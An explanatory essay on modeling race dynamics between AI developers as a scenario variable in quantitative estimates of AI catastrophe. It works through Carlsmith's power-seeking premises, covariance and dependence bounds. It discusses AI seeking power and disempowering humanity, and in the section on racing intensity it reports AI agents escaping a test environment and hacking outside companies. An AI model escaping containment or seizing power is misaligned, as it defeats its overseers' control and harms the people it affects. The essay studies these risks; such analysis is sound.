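# Modeling racing intensity as a scenario variable in quantitative AI catastrophe estimates

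## What does a headline AI catastrophe probability multiply, and when does that assume independence?

People who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence often summarize their view as the probability that AI causes a catastrophe for humanity as a whole by some date. We call this number the headline probability and the date its horizon. Some state it directly as an overall judgment, while others break the catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each and multiply. The steps nearly always include, in some form, developers building AI powerful enough to do the damage and that AI turning out to be misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend.

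Competition between developers can affect both steps. Companies or countries racing for the lead may build powerful AI sooner and take less care to make it safe. If so, the two probabilities rise and fall together, and multiplying them as if they were independent gives the wrong product. The size of the error depends on exactly which probabilities were multiplied.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The classic statement is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), in which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070, roughly an event that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential. The argument concerns APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These AI systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and they model the world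 well enough to predict what gaining power over people would achieve. Carlsmith gives each premise of the argument a probability, assuming that all the earlier premises are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
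| Aligned APS systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5 percent, and would add a point or two for catastrophes that do not fit all six premises. He treats the figure as rough. When he used low-end values for the premises, the product fell to about 1 percent, and with high-end values it rose to about 40 percent. He also tried drawing each premise's value at random from a range, which narrowed the spread but, as he notes in a footnote, "fails to capture certain sorts of correlations". Setting every premise low, or every premise high,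 assumes that the errors all run in the same direction. Drawing each value separately assumes that the errors are independent, so a high draw on one premise tends to be offset by middling or low draws on others. The actual correlation could lie anywhere between these two cases.

Carlsmith no longer holds the 5 percent estimate. In May 2022 he added a note raising it to above 10 percent, and in November 2025, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he wrote of a "double-digit" probability that the technology destroys humanity's future. The later statement has no 2070 horizon, so it is not strictly a third estimate of the same quantity, but it clearly does not suggest a return toward 5 percent. The six-premise version is still the useful one here because its parts are visible.

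### Why multiplying conditional probabilities is exact

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is true. Suppose an island has a ferry and an airport. Over 100 winter days, the ferry stays in port on 20 and the airport closes on 25. Both happen on 15 days. The probability that the airport closes is 25 percent. The probability that it closes given that the ferry is in port is 15 out of 20, or 75 percent.

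Now take the chance that an islander can leave by neither route. Counting days gives 15 percent. Multiplying gives the same answer, provided that the second number is the conditional one: 20 percent times 75 percent is 15 percent. In symbols, with the bar read as "given",

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A).

This is the chain rule, and it extends to any number of steps as long as each step's probability is conditional on all the steps before it. It doesn't require the ferry and the airport to be independent. The same storms stop both, and the 75 percent already reflects that. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) applies this to AI risk. It writes the probability of an existential outcome that follows a civilization-scale catastrophe as the probability of the catastrophe times the conditional probability of the outcome, and notes that this step doesn't assume independence.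 The paper does need that assumption when it considers multiplying separate probabilities of avoiding extinction, collapse and disempowerment, because those outcomes may share causes.

Independence is the special case in which A occurring doesn't change the probability of B, so P(B | A) equals P(B). Someone who assumed independence in the island example would multiply 20 percent by 25 percent and get a 5 percent chance of being stranded, a third of the true figure.

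Each of Carlsmith's six probabilities is conditional on the earlier premises. An appendix to Carlsmith's report compresses the argument into three premises and omits the one about incentives. The probability that alignment is much harder then drops from 40 percent to 35 percent, since without strong incentives a misaligned system is less likely to look worth deploying. If strong incentives have an 80 percent chance, and the alignment premise has a 40 percent chance when they are present, it must have about a 15 percent chance when they are absent, because 0.8 × 40 plus 0.2 × 15 makes 35. Incentives and alignment difficulty are therefore quite strongly dependent, but the six-premise product needs no correction because its 40 percent is already conditional on strong incentives. Using 35 percent there instead would give 4.5 percent, whereas the chain rule gives 5.1 percent.

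Multiplying probabilities does not by itself assume independence, contrary to a common complaint about estimates of this kind. The open question is whether the numbers people multiply are really conditional probabilities.

### Where independence comes in

The premises can be grouped into two factors. The capability factor is the probability that developers build and use, by a stated date, AI able to cause the catastrophe. The misalignment factor is the probability that such AI, if developers build it, pursues unintended goals in a way that leads to catastrophe. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew this division as a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to trace how failures combine. At the top of the tree, catastrophe requires both that an AI gain a decisive advantage over humanity and that its actions be unsafe. They put no probabilities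 on the tree, and anyone who adds them has to decide whether the two branches are independent, because the "and" joining them does not settle that.

Carlsmith's first two premises multiply to 52 percent and serve as a capability factor; the remaining four multiply to just under 10 percent and serve as a misalignment factor. This split is rough but good enough to show the difficulty. The first two premises concern whether people can build APS systems and have reason to, which is not quite the same as whether they do, and the third and fourth cover part of the deployment decision.

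An estimator asked how likely advanced AI is to be misaligned would naturally picture a typical future, with typical levels of competition, regulation and safety research, and judge how things would go if powerful AI appeared in it. This gives P(B), an average over all futures, including those in which nobody builds such AI before the horizon. The product requires P(B | A), the risk in futures where the AI is built in time. The two are equal if the futures with and without such AI are alike in everything that affects alignment. If those futures differ, an estimator who supplies P(B) has unintentionally assumed independence.

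Racing is a reason to expect them to differ. It speeds up capability, which makes powerful AI likelier to arrive before any given date, and it takes time and resources away from alignment. Carlsmith describes how effort spent on making a system safe can't go toward scaling up what it can do, so a developer who would have been careful with a secure lead may accept more risk when the lead is in doubt, and rivals who see this may accept more risk in turn. In a later essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith puts illustrative numbers on a contest between two countries. From one country's point of view, the chance of extinction is 50 percent if it builds superintelligence and its rival does not, 60 percent if the rival gets there first, and perhaps 10 percent if neither rushes. These figures are made up for a point about game theory, but they show how much the misalignment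 factor could depend on the pace of the contest.

Racing would then be a common cause, as the storms are for the ferry and the airport. Learning that powerful AI exists by the horizon would be some evidence that developers had raced, and therefore some evidence that they had skimped on alignment. This depends on racing leading developers to skimp, and Carlsmith is wary of assuming that competition generally has that effect. He notes that pharmaceutical companies compete hard to be first to market without an obvious race to the bottom on safety, possibly because regulation, liability and market pressure prevent one. Whether AI resembles pharmaceuticals in this respect is an empirical question.

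Carlsmith warns that estimators using his method may answer the average question instead of the conditional one, because it may be hard to imagine properly what they would believe if the earlier premises had come true. The premises then "may get treated as less correlated than they are". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, made the same criticism of multi-step forecasts in general. His example in *The multiple stage fallacy* is Nate Silver's forecast of the 2016 Republican nomination, which gave Donald Trump a 50 percent chance of clearing each of six hurdles, or under 2 percent for all six. After Trump had cleared four, the forecast implied a 25 percent chance of clearing the last two, while prediction markets gave him 74 percent. A candidate who clears four hurdles probably has strengths that help with the fifth. Still, one nomination cannot show whether Silver neglected this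 dependence or gave Trump too low a chance at every hurdle.

A survey by the forecasting company Good Judgment gives a more direct, though still imperfect, test of whether people condition each premise on the earlier ones. It asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, for probabilities on each of Carlsmith's premises and on the whole argument. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, reports median answers of 80, 90, 58, 25, 5 and 40 percent for the premises, which multiply to about 0.2 percent. The median answer for all six together was 1 percent, about five times as much. Forecasters who failed to condition when they took the premises one at a time could produce this gap, and the survey asked them about this worry. But taking medians can also produce such a gap. For example, three forecasters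 who condition perfectly might give two premises probabilities of 90 and 20 percent, 20 and 90 percent, and 20 and 20 percent. Their products are 18, 18 and 4 percent, with a median of 18 percent, but the median for each premise is 20 percent, and those medians multiply to 4 percent. The fivefold gap is therefore at most weak evidence that the superforecasters failed to condition.

A later restatement can also drop the conditioning from an estimate that originally included it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates Carlsmith's six premises as unconditional claims and says so in a footnote. This does no harm there, because Thorstad disputes the premises and never multiplies them. A reader who assigned probabilities to the restated premises and multiplied them would be assuming independence.

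A subtler and probably more common way to assume independence is to change one premise and keep the rest. Carlsmith invites readers with different views about the speed of AI progress to replace his 65 percent with their own figure. If a reader raises it to 90 percent and changes nothing else, the total rises from 5.1 to 7.1 percent. That is right if the reader's reason for expecting AI sooner has no bearing on alignment, for example if they think building the AI is easier than Carlsmith thought, and equally so for careful and careless developers. If the reason is that companies are now racing, the later premises should change too, and leaving them alone treats them as independent of when AI arrives. Multiplying the probability of AI by a given date from one survey by a misalignment risk from another also treats them as independent.

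The independent baseline, against which all these cases can be compared, is the average capability factor multiplied by the average misalignment factor, both taken over all the futures under consideration, raced or not. An estimator gets this headline by answering each question for the average world. Carlsmith's 5 percent should not be confused with this baseline, because if he conditioned as well as he intended, it already includes any link that racing creates between the two factors, and adjusting it for racing again would count that link twice.

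### Dependence shift and level effect

Bringing racing into an estimate can change the headline probability in two ways, one of which leaves the average of each factor unchanged. Suppose an estimator puts the capability factor at 50 percent and the misalignment factor at 20 percent, which gives a headline of 10 percent if the two are independent. The estimator then decides that powerful AI will mostly arrive in futures where developers race, and that the misalignment risk in the futures where it arrives is 26 percent. Powerful AI still arrives in half of all futures, and the misalignment risk across all futures is still 20 percent, because it is 14 percent in the half where powerful AI does not arrive in time. But the headline is now 50 percent of 26 percent, which is 13 percent.

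Those 3 extra points are the dependence shift: the headline that comes from multiplying the factors within each level of racing and then averaging, minus the independent baseline, with both averages held fixed. When racing is the only link between the factors, the shift can be written

dependence shift = P(C) × [P(M | C) − P(M)],

where C stands for capable AI arriving by the horizon and M for its being misaligned, with catastrophic results, if developers build it. Here that is 0.5 × (0.26 − 0.20), or 0.03. Dividing instead of subtracting gives the dependence ratio, in this case 1.3. The formula also shows when there is nothing to worry about. If capable AI is certain to arrive by the horizon, then conditioning on its arrival changes nothing, and the shift is zero however badly racing damages alignment.

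Thinking about racing may instead change the averages themselves. An estimator who had assumed careful labs and little racing might raise the average probability of misalignment from 20 to 30 percent. The headline then rises to 15 percent, even if capability and misalignment are fully independent. This level effect can also change the capability factor, and it can lower the headline if the estimator had assumed more intense racing than the evidence supports.

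| What the estimator takes from racing | Average misalignment factor | Misalignment risk where capable AI arrives | Independent baseline | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Dependence only | 20% | 26% | 10% | 13% |
| Higher level only | 30% | 30% | 15% | 15% |
| Both | 30% | 36% | 15% | 18% |

The capability factor is 50 percent in every row. Someone who went from the top row to the bottom one might well report that "accounting for race dynamics" had nearly doubled the risk, from 10 to 18 percent. Of those 8 points, 5 are a level effect and only 3 come from dependence. An estimator whose averages already allow for a realistic amount of competition should therefore add only the 3 points, or nothing if they have also conditioned properly.

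Published revisions seldom show which part of an estimate changed. In a May 2022 note, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate from 5 percent to above 10 percent without revising the individual factors. The increase could reflect a higher capability factor, a higher misalignment factor, a closer link between them, or some combination of these.

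## How does averaging over race scenarios bring in dependence?

Few people can judge by reflection alone how likely misalignment is in only those futures where capable AI arrives. It is easier to picture one kind of future at a time, such as one where several companies race to be first, and estimate how likely capable AI is in that future and how likely it is to be misaligned. These estimates are enough to work out the probability of misalignment given that capable AI arrives.

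### From scenarios to a headline

The estimator begins by dividing the future into race scenarios that do not overlap and that between them cover every possibility. Each scenario gets a race weight, the probability that the future turns out that way, so the weights add up to 1. Within each scenario the estimator judges the capability factor and the misalignment factor and multiplies them. The headline is the average of these products, with each product counting in proportion to its race weight. For scenarios numbered 1, 2 and so on, with race weight w, capability factor c and misalignment factor m,

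scenario mixture = w₁c₁m₁ + w₂c₂m₂ + …

Suppose there are just two scenarios, an intense race and a coordinated pace, and that they are equally likely. The figures are purely illustrative.

| Race scenario | Race weight | Capability factor | Misalignment factor | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intense race | 50% | 80% | 40% | 32% |
| Coordinated pace | 50% | 40% | 10% | 4% |
| Weighted average | | 60% | 25% | 18% |

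Multiplying the two averages, 60 percent and 25 percent, gives an independent baseline of 15 percent. The scenario mixture is 18 percent, so the dependence shift is 3 percentage points and the dependence ratio is 1.2.

Counting futures gives the same answer. Out of 100 futures, 50 contain an intense race. Capable AI arrives in 40 of those and is misaligned in 16 of the 40. In the 50 futures with a coordinated pace, capable AI arrives in 20 and is misaligned in 2. That makes 18 catastrophes. The count assumes that capability and misalignment are independent within each group of 50, which is a weaker assumption than independence across all 100.

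Risk modelers draw this structure as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from each variable to the variables that depend on it. Here one arrow would run from racing to capability and another to misalignment, with none between capability and misalignment. The models of AI-assisted cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) are networks of this kind, and they condition each variable's probabilities only on the variables that point to it. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that simpler models often treat variables as independent or weakly correlated and so miss dependencies that a network can represent. They also warn that experts struggle to supply well-calibrated numbers for such networks. Racing adds only a few numbers, since the independent baseline needs two, two scenarios need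 five, and three need eight. Some scenario-specific figures already exist. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses as an input a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed and about 40 percent under a regime that caps each company's risk.

Sienicki and Sienicki make competitive pressure a variable in one of four pathways to catastrophe; the other three are misalignment, misuse and organizational failure. They add that the pathways interact because competition may weaken safeguards. In a scenario mixture, by contrast, racing affects the estimate only through the factors it changes. This makes the interaction explicit but leaves out any harm that competition causes in other ways.

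### Where the extra points come from

The 3 extra points are the covariance of the capability and misalignment factors, which measures how much they rise and fall together. In the intense race, the capability factor is 20 points above its average and the misalignment factor is 15 points above its average. Under a coordinated pace, they are 20 and 15 points below. Multiplying the two deviations gives 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03 in the race and (−0.2) × (−0.15) = 0.03 under coordination. The covariance is the weighted average of these products, which is 0.03, or 3 points.

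This works for any set of scenarios. Write each scenario's capability factor as the average c̄ plus a deviation, and its misalignment factor as the average m̄ plus a deviation. Their product then has four terms: the product of the averages, each average times the other factor's deviation, and the product of the two deviations. Deviations from an average themselves average to zero, so the two middle terms vanish when the estimator averages over scenarios. What remains is

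scenario mixture = c̄ × m̄ + Cov(c, m).

The first term is the independent baseline, and the covariance is the dependence shift.

With two scenarios the covariance has a simple form. Let w be the weight of the intense race, Δc the gap between the two capability factors and Δm the gap between the two misalignment factors. In the race, capability is (1 − w)Δc above its average, and under coordination it is wΔc below. Misalignment follows the same pattern. The average product of the deviations is w(1 − w)²ΔcΔm + (1 − w)w²ΔcΔm, which simplifies to

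dependence shift = w(1 − w) × Δc × Δm.

In the example this is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.03 again. If racing brings capable AI forward without making it less safe, Δm is zero and so is the shift. The shift is also zero if racing reduces safety without bringing capable AI forward. If one factor rises with racing while the other falls, the shift is negative.

The shift also depends on how uncertain it is which scenario will occur. The term w(1 − w) reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the two scenarios are equally likely and falls to 0.09 when either has a 90 percent chance. In the next table, the four factors from the example stay the same and only the weight on the intense race changes.

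| Weight on intense race | Average capability factor | Average misalignment factor | Independent baseline | Scenario mixture | Dependence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44% | 13% | 5.7% | 6.8% | 1.19 |
| 25% | 50% | 17.5% | 8.75% | 11% | 1.26 |
| 50% | 60% | 25% | 15% | 18% | 1.20 |
| 75% | 70% | 32.5% | 22.75% | 25% | 1.10 |
| 90% | 76% | 37% | 28.1% | 29.2% | 1.04 |

From top to bottom, the headline rises by 22.4 points, more than quadrupling, and the baseline rises by the same amount. The dependence shift is about 1.1 points at both ends, so the whole increase is a level effect. An estimator who is confident that a race is under way has little dependence to correct for. The ratio is largest when a race is possible but not expected. At a race weight of 25 percent, the race scenario supplies 8 of the 11 points in the headline, while the calm scenario still lowers both averages.

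With more than two scenarios, the covariance is a sum over pairs of scenarios. Each pair's term is the product of the two scenarios' weights, the difference between their capability factors and the difference between their misalignment factors. If harder racing never lowers either factor, every term is zero or positive, and so is the covariance. A moderate race could be added with a weight of 50 percent, a capability factor of 60 percent and a misalignment factor of 25 percent, leaving weights of 25 percent each for the intense race and the coordinated pace. The averages are then the same as before, but the shift falls from 3 points to 1.5 because less of the probability is at the extremes.

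The mathematics comes from research on software reliability. Engineers sometimes commission several versions of a critical program from separate teams, hoping that the versions will not fail together. Eckhardt and Lee, in *A theoretical basis for the analysis of redundant software*, modeled how such versions can fail together even though the teams work independently, because some inputs are hard for everyone. The difficulty of the input corresponds to racing here. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies the model to AI systems that write code and AI systems that check it. The chance that a flaw gets past both is the product of their average failure rates plus a covariance, which cannot be negative if both failure rates rise with difficulty. Ghanem also divides the observed rate of joint failure by the rate that independence predicts, which gives the dependence ratio under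 another name. A ratio of 1 means independence, a higher ratio means that failures cluster, and a lower ratio means that the pair fails together less often than independence predicts.

Researchers can measure the ratio in software. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports a test of programs written by AI coding agents on a million inputs. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply about 115 inputs on which at least two failed. The actual number was 429, about 3.7 times as many. The experiment confirms that a shared difficulty can produce a large ratio between parties that never communicate. It is little help in estimating the ratio for AI catastrophe, which can't be measured over repeated trials and has to come from judgments about each scenario.

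### The same result as an update

The estimator can also reach 18 percent by updating the probability of an intense race on the arrival of capable AI. The intense race starts at even odds. Capable AI is twice as likely in that scenario (80 percent) as in the other scenario (40 percent), so its arrival moves the odds of an intense race from 1:1 to 2:1, or from 50 to 67 percent. The misalignment risk given capable AI is then two-thirds of 40 percent plus one-third of 10 percent, which is 30 percent. Multiplying by the 60 percent chance that capable AI arrives gives 18 percent.

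If capable AI has not arrived by the horizon, the probability of the race scenario falls to 25 percent, and the misalignment risk, for AI that developers might have built, falls to 17.5 percent. This lower risk offsets the higher risk in futures where capable AI arrives. Sixty percent of 30 plus 40 percent of 17.5 is 25, the average that the estimator started with. The estimator's judgment of how dangerous AI is has not changed, but the risk is now concentrated in the futures where AI can do harm.

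The average capability factor appears in both the mixture and the baseline, so it cancels from their ratio and leaves

dependence ratio = P(M | C) ÷ P(M),

where C is again the arrival of capable AI and M its being misaligned if developers build it. In the example this is 30 divided by 25. An estimator who finds the covariance formula opaque can ask how much more worried about misalignment they would be on learning that capable AI had arrived by the horizon. If the answer is a fifth more, the ratio is 1.2.

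Only the relative size of the capability factors matters for this update. If they were 8 and 4 percent instead of 80 and 40, arrival would still double the odds of a race and the ratio would still be 1.2. The shift would shrink to 0.3 percentage points, because the baseline would be 1.5 percent. A near-term headline estimate can therefore have a substantial ratio but change little in absolute terms.

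The update also shows how an estimator can count racing twice. Race weights are probabilities across all futures, including those in which capable AI never arrives in time. An estimator who thinks mainly about futures with powerful AI may judge a race to be 67 percent likely, which is correct for those futures, and then use 67 percent as the race weight. The mixture is then 22.7 percent instead of 18 percent, because multiplying by the capability factors counts the arrival of capable AI as evidence a second time.

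### How large the ratio can get

However strongly racing links the two factors, the probability that capable AI arrives and is misaligned cannot exceed the smaller of the two averages, because two events cannot happen together more often than either happens at all. It also cannot be below zero, or below the sum of the two averages minus 1, because two events whose probabilities add up to more than 1 must overlap. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) sets out these limits, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, and shows how much a risk analyst can conclude from them without knowing anything about dependence. If the analyst is confident that the dependence is not negative, the lower limit rises to the product of the averages.

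For averages of 60 and 25 percent, the joint probability lies between 0 and 25 percent if the analyst assumes nothing about dependence, and between 15 and 25 percent if the analyst rules out negative dependence. The example's 18 percent is 3 points above the 15 percent that independence would give, out of a possible 10. The joint probability would reach 25 percent only if developers built AI in time in every future where it would be misaligned.

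Dividing the upper limit by the baseline cancels the smaller average and leaves a cap on the ratio:

dependence ratio ≤ 1 ÷ (the larger of the two averages).

If the larger of the two averages is 60 percent, the ratio cannot exceed 1.67. If the capability factor averages 80 percent, the ratio cannot exceed 1.25, whatever the estimator believes about racing. With only two factors, correlation can therefore multiply the risk several times over only if both averages are low.

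When both are very low, the cap is hardly a constraint. Ferson and colleagues estimate the risk that a pressure tank ruptures while a pump fills it. The tank ruptures if either of two components fails alone, or if a pressure switch fails together with at least one of three other parts. The switch fails about once in 10,000 uses, and the other parts are about as reliable. If the failures are independent, the switch and another part fail together less than twice in 100 million uses. If nothing is known about their dependence, the figure could be as high as 1 in 10,000, several thousand times as much. The effect on the total rupture risk is much smaller, because most of the baseline risk comes from components that can cause a rupture alone. Assuming independence throughout gives a risk of 3.5 in 100,000, and assuming nothing about dependence gives a range from 3 to 14 in 100,000. Ferson and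 colleagues conclude that analysts should assume nothing about dependence by default, instead of assuming independence. That is sound advice for engineers who want a guaranteed bound, but for an AI estimate it yields a range as wide as 0 to 25 percent, and most people have views about racing that can narrow it.

Picking a correlation coefficient instead of using scenarios leaves the joint probability ambiguous unless we specify how the correlation is defined and which quantities it relates. Ferson and colleagues take two events with probabilities of 29 and 22 percent, which have a joint probability of 6.4 percent if they are independent. A correlation of 0.2 raises it to 10.1 percent under one standard definition but only to about 7 percent under another. In the race example, the capability and misalignment factors are perfectly correlated across the two scenarios, since both are high in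 one and low in the other. But the correlation between the events themselves, whether capable AI arrives and whether it would be misaligned, is only 0.14 under the first of those definitions. Both correlations are correct, but neither is enough to calculate the ratio of 1.2 without the underlying factors.

### When capable AI is nearly certain

If racing raises the chance of capable AI from 90 to 95 percent, the arrival of capable AI is almost no evidence of a race. With the same equal weights and misalignment factors of 40 and 10 percent, the baseline is 23.1 percent and the mixture is 23.5 percent, a ratio of about 1.02.

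A distant horizon has the same effect, because it gives even slow developers time to finish. Suppose capable AI arrives at a steady rate in each scenario, with an 80 percent chance of arriving within ten years in a race and a 40 percent chance under coordination. If the misalignment factors also stay fixed, the ratio depends on the horizon as follows.

| Horizon | Capability factor, intense race | Capability factor, coordinated pace | Independent baseline | Scenario mixture | Dependence ratio |
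|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 55% | 23% | 9.7% | 12.2% | 1.25 |
| 10 years | 80% | 40% | 15% | 18% | 1.20 |
| 20 years | 96% | 64% | 20% | 22.4% | 1.12 |
| 40 years | 99.8% | 87% | 23.4% | 24.3% | 1.04 |

Both headline estimates approach 25 percent, the average misalignment factor, and the gap between them closes. The correction for dependence can therefore be very different for a forecast of the next five years than for one of the rest of the century, even if all other assumptions are the same. Holding the misalignment factors fixed is a simplification, since AI that arrives decades later may benefit from the additional safety research done by then.

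Racing can still be harmful when the ratio is small in these conditions, because an estimator who overlooks the race will still set the average misalignment factor too low. The misalignment factor can also saturate. If someone thinks capable AI would almost certainly be misaligned whether or not developers race, their misalignment factor has little room to vary, so their ratio is also close to 1.

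### More factors, more dependence

Many estimates multiply more than two probabilities, and racing may affect several of them. It could make developers more likely to build capable AI, misalign it, and deploy it without adequate tests, and slower to shut it down. Suppose each factor is 60 percent in an intense race and 20 percent under a coordinated pace. With the two scenarios weighted equally, each factor averages 40 percent.

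| Factors that racing affects | Independent baseline | Scenario mixture | Dependence shift | Dependence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 20% | 4 points | 1.25 |
| 3 | 6.4% | 11.2% | 4.8 points | 1.75 |
| 4 | 2.6% | 6.6% | 4 points | 2.6 |
| 5 | 1.0% | 3.9% | 2.9 points | 3.8 |

The ratio grows with the number of factors because each factor in the race scenario is 1.5 times its average, and these multiples compound. With five factors, the race product is 7.8 percent and the coordinated product is 0.03 percent, so nearly all of the headline estimate comes from the race weight times the race product. The ratio of 3.8 here corresponds to a rise from about 1 percent to about 4 percent. The increase in percentage points peaks at three factors and then declines, because with enough factors even the race scenario becomes unlikely to end in catastrophe.

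*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) considers ten AI safety techniques, each with a 10 percent chance of failing, any one of which would be enough to prevent disaster. If their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. In the extreme case, where the failures are perfectly correlated, each technique fails exactly when the others do, so the chance that all ten fail is 10 percent, the same as with a single technique. Racing is unlikely to make failures that strongly correlated, but it could weaken many safeguards at once, for example by giving every safety team in a company less time before launch.

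Factors that racing does not affect cancel out of the ratio, because they multiply the baseline and the mixture by the same amount. Carlsmith's last premise, that a permanent loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe, is probably one of these factors. Its 95 percent concerns the value of an outcome, and it is hard to see why a race beforehand would change that. The ratio therefore depends on how many factors vary with racing, which may be far fewer than the number of premises.

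The ratio also depends on how many factors the estimator splits the argument into. If the estimator merges two of the three factors, the merged factor is 36 percent in the race and 4 percent under coordination, for an average of 20 percent. The mixture is still 11.2 percent because the scenarios haven't changed. But the baseline is now 40 percent of 20 percent, or 8 percent, so the ratio falls from 1.75 to 1.4. It falls because the merged factor's average includes the dependence between its two parts, which multiplying their separate averages leaves out.

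A dependence ratio therefore measures the error from multiplying averages in a particular breakdown, not a fixed fact about AI risk. This error also explains part of Yudkowsky's complaint about forecasts with many stages. If all the stages share a cause and the forecaster estimates each one for the average world, adding detail to the argument lowers the final estimate even when the detail is correct.

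### Links that remain within a scenario

Everything so far has assumed that within a single race scenario, the arrival of capable AI is no evidence about misalignment. Statisticians call this conditional independence. Any link that survives is residual dependence, and the law of total covariance shows where it enters. The covariance between two events is the covariance of their probabilities across scenarios plus the average of their covariances within scenarios. The full headline is therefore

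headline = c̄ × m̄ + covariance across scenarios + average covariance within scenarios.

The scenario mixture includes the first two terms and sets the third to zero.

Scenarios that are too coarse are one source of residual dependence. Suppose the intense race in the original example combines two equally likely situations. In an all-out race, the capability factor is 90 percent and the misalignment factor is 50 percent. In a less extreme race, they are 70 and 30 percent. The averages within the race scenario are still 80 and 40 percent, so the original table looks right. But the two factors have a covariance of 0.01 within that scenario, which has a weight of one half, so the covariance adds 0.5 percentage points and the headline estimate is 18.5 percent. Splitting the scenario in two would have captured those points in the second term of the formula and left the total the same. How much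 dependence is attributed to racing and how much is left as residual therefore depends partly on how the estimator divides the future into scenarios.

Dividing the race scenarios more finely cannot remove all dependence, because one factor may influence the other directly. In Ghanem's example, a human reviewer reads a machine's verdict before forming a view, so the two judgments are no longer independent. For AI, the most likely direct link is timing. A technical breakthrough could bring capable AI early even if developers are coordinating, and Barrett and Baum point out that early arrival leaves less opportunity to design a safe system. That would make the remaining dependence positive. They also note that early arrival could make the AI's subsequent improvement slower and easier to contain, which would have the opposite effect. The sign of the remaining dependence is therefore unclear,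 so omitting a direct link won't necessarily make the headline estimate too low.

The Fréchet limits bound the joint probability within each scenario. In the intense race, with factors of 80 and 40 percent, the joint probability must lie between 20 and 40 percent. Under a coordinated pace, with factors of 40 and 10 percent, it must lie between 0 and 10 percent. Averaging the two scenarios puts the headline between 10 and 25 percent, compared with 0 to 25 percent without scenarios. Using race scenarios therefore raises the lower limit but leaves the upper limit unchanged. If residual dependence can only be positive, the range narrows to 18 to 25 percent. In this example, residual dependence could in principle add 7 points, more than twice what racing adds through the averages.

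An estimator can avoid the assumption by changing the second question to how likely AI is to be misaligned given an intense race that has produced capable AI by the horizon, rather than given an intense race alone. The chain rule then holds exactly within each scenario. In the example with two kinds of race, the answer rises from 40 to 41.25 percent because the all-out race is more likely to have produced capable AI, and the mixture gives the correct 18.5 percent. The revised question brings back some of the difficulty that Carlsmith described, since the estimator again has to imagine that capable AI has arrived. This is easier within a scenario because the scenario specifies how hard developers were competing, so the estimator has less to infer from the arrival itself.

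## What should racing intensity mean, and how likely is each level?

Before assigning probabilities to "intense race" and "coordinated pace", an estimator has to decide which futures each name covers. As before, the scenarios must not overlap and must cover every possible future. The feature that separates them has to come before the capability and misalignment factors, or it can't be a cause of them. It also has to leave signs that outsiders can observe, or no news could change a race weight. Each extra scenario adds three numbers to estimate, so there should be no more scenarios than the estimator can tell apart.

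The timing requirement is hard to meet. Competition changes from month to month, so the estimator has to pick a date, such as the end of 2028, and sort futures by how intense the race is then. An early date misses laws and treaties that take years to negotiate. If the date is late, capable AI may already exist by then, and its misbehavior may be the reason for the laws. Misaligned behavior has already slowed the race on a small scale. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause its own model training.

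### Why "unsafe development" is the wrong definition

Experiments on AI races often reduce the race to a choice between safe and unsafe development. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a game from earlier work by Domingos and Han in which two companies make this choice every round. A company that chooses safe development pays a cost and moves one step forward. A company that chooses unsafe development moves one and a half steps but raises its own risk of a setback. The race ends after a hidden number of rounds, and the company in front wins a prize.

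This is a sensible design for studying when people cut corners, but a poor way to define a race scenario. "Unsafe" here means both faster and riskier, so both factors are higher in the unsafe scenario by construction, whether or not competition is the cause. If developers were careless because they doubted that AI is dangerous, and would be just as careless without rivals, sorting futures by carelessness would still give a positive dependence shift. The headline estimate could still be correct, because any exclusive and exhaustive set of scenarios gives the right total if the numbers within each scenario are right. But the person making the estimate would wrongly attribute the shift to racing and expect a treaty that ended the race to remove it.

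The weights also become harder to judge. In the extreme case, the estimator could define one scenario as "developers would build misaligned AI" and the other as "developers would build aligned AI". The misalignment factors are then 100 and 0 percent by definition, so estimating the race weight means estimating the probability of misalignment itself.

How dangerous a technology is can also affect whether companies develop it unsafely, whereas a race scenario is supposed to help explain the danger. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyzes a version of the game in which each company is either always safe or always unsafe. Their behavior depends on the maximum chance that a company loses its winnings through carelessness. Below about 52 percent, the only stable outcome is for both companies to be unsafe, and above about 92 percent it is for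 both to be safe.

### Five definitions and a hard case

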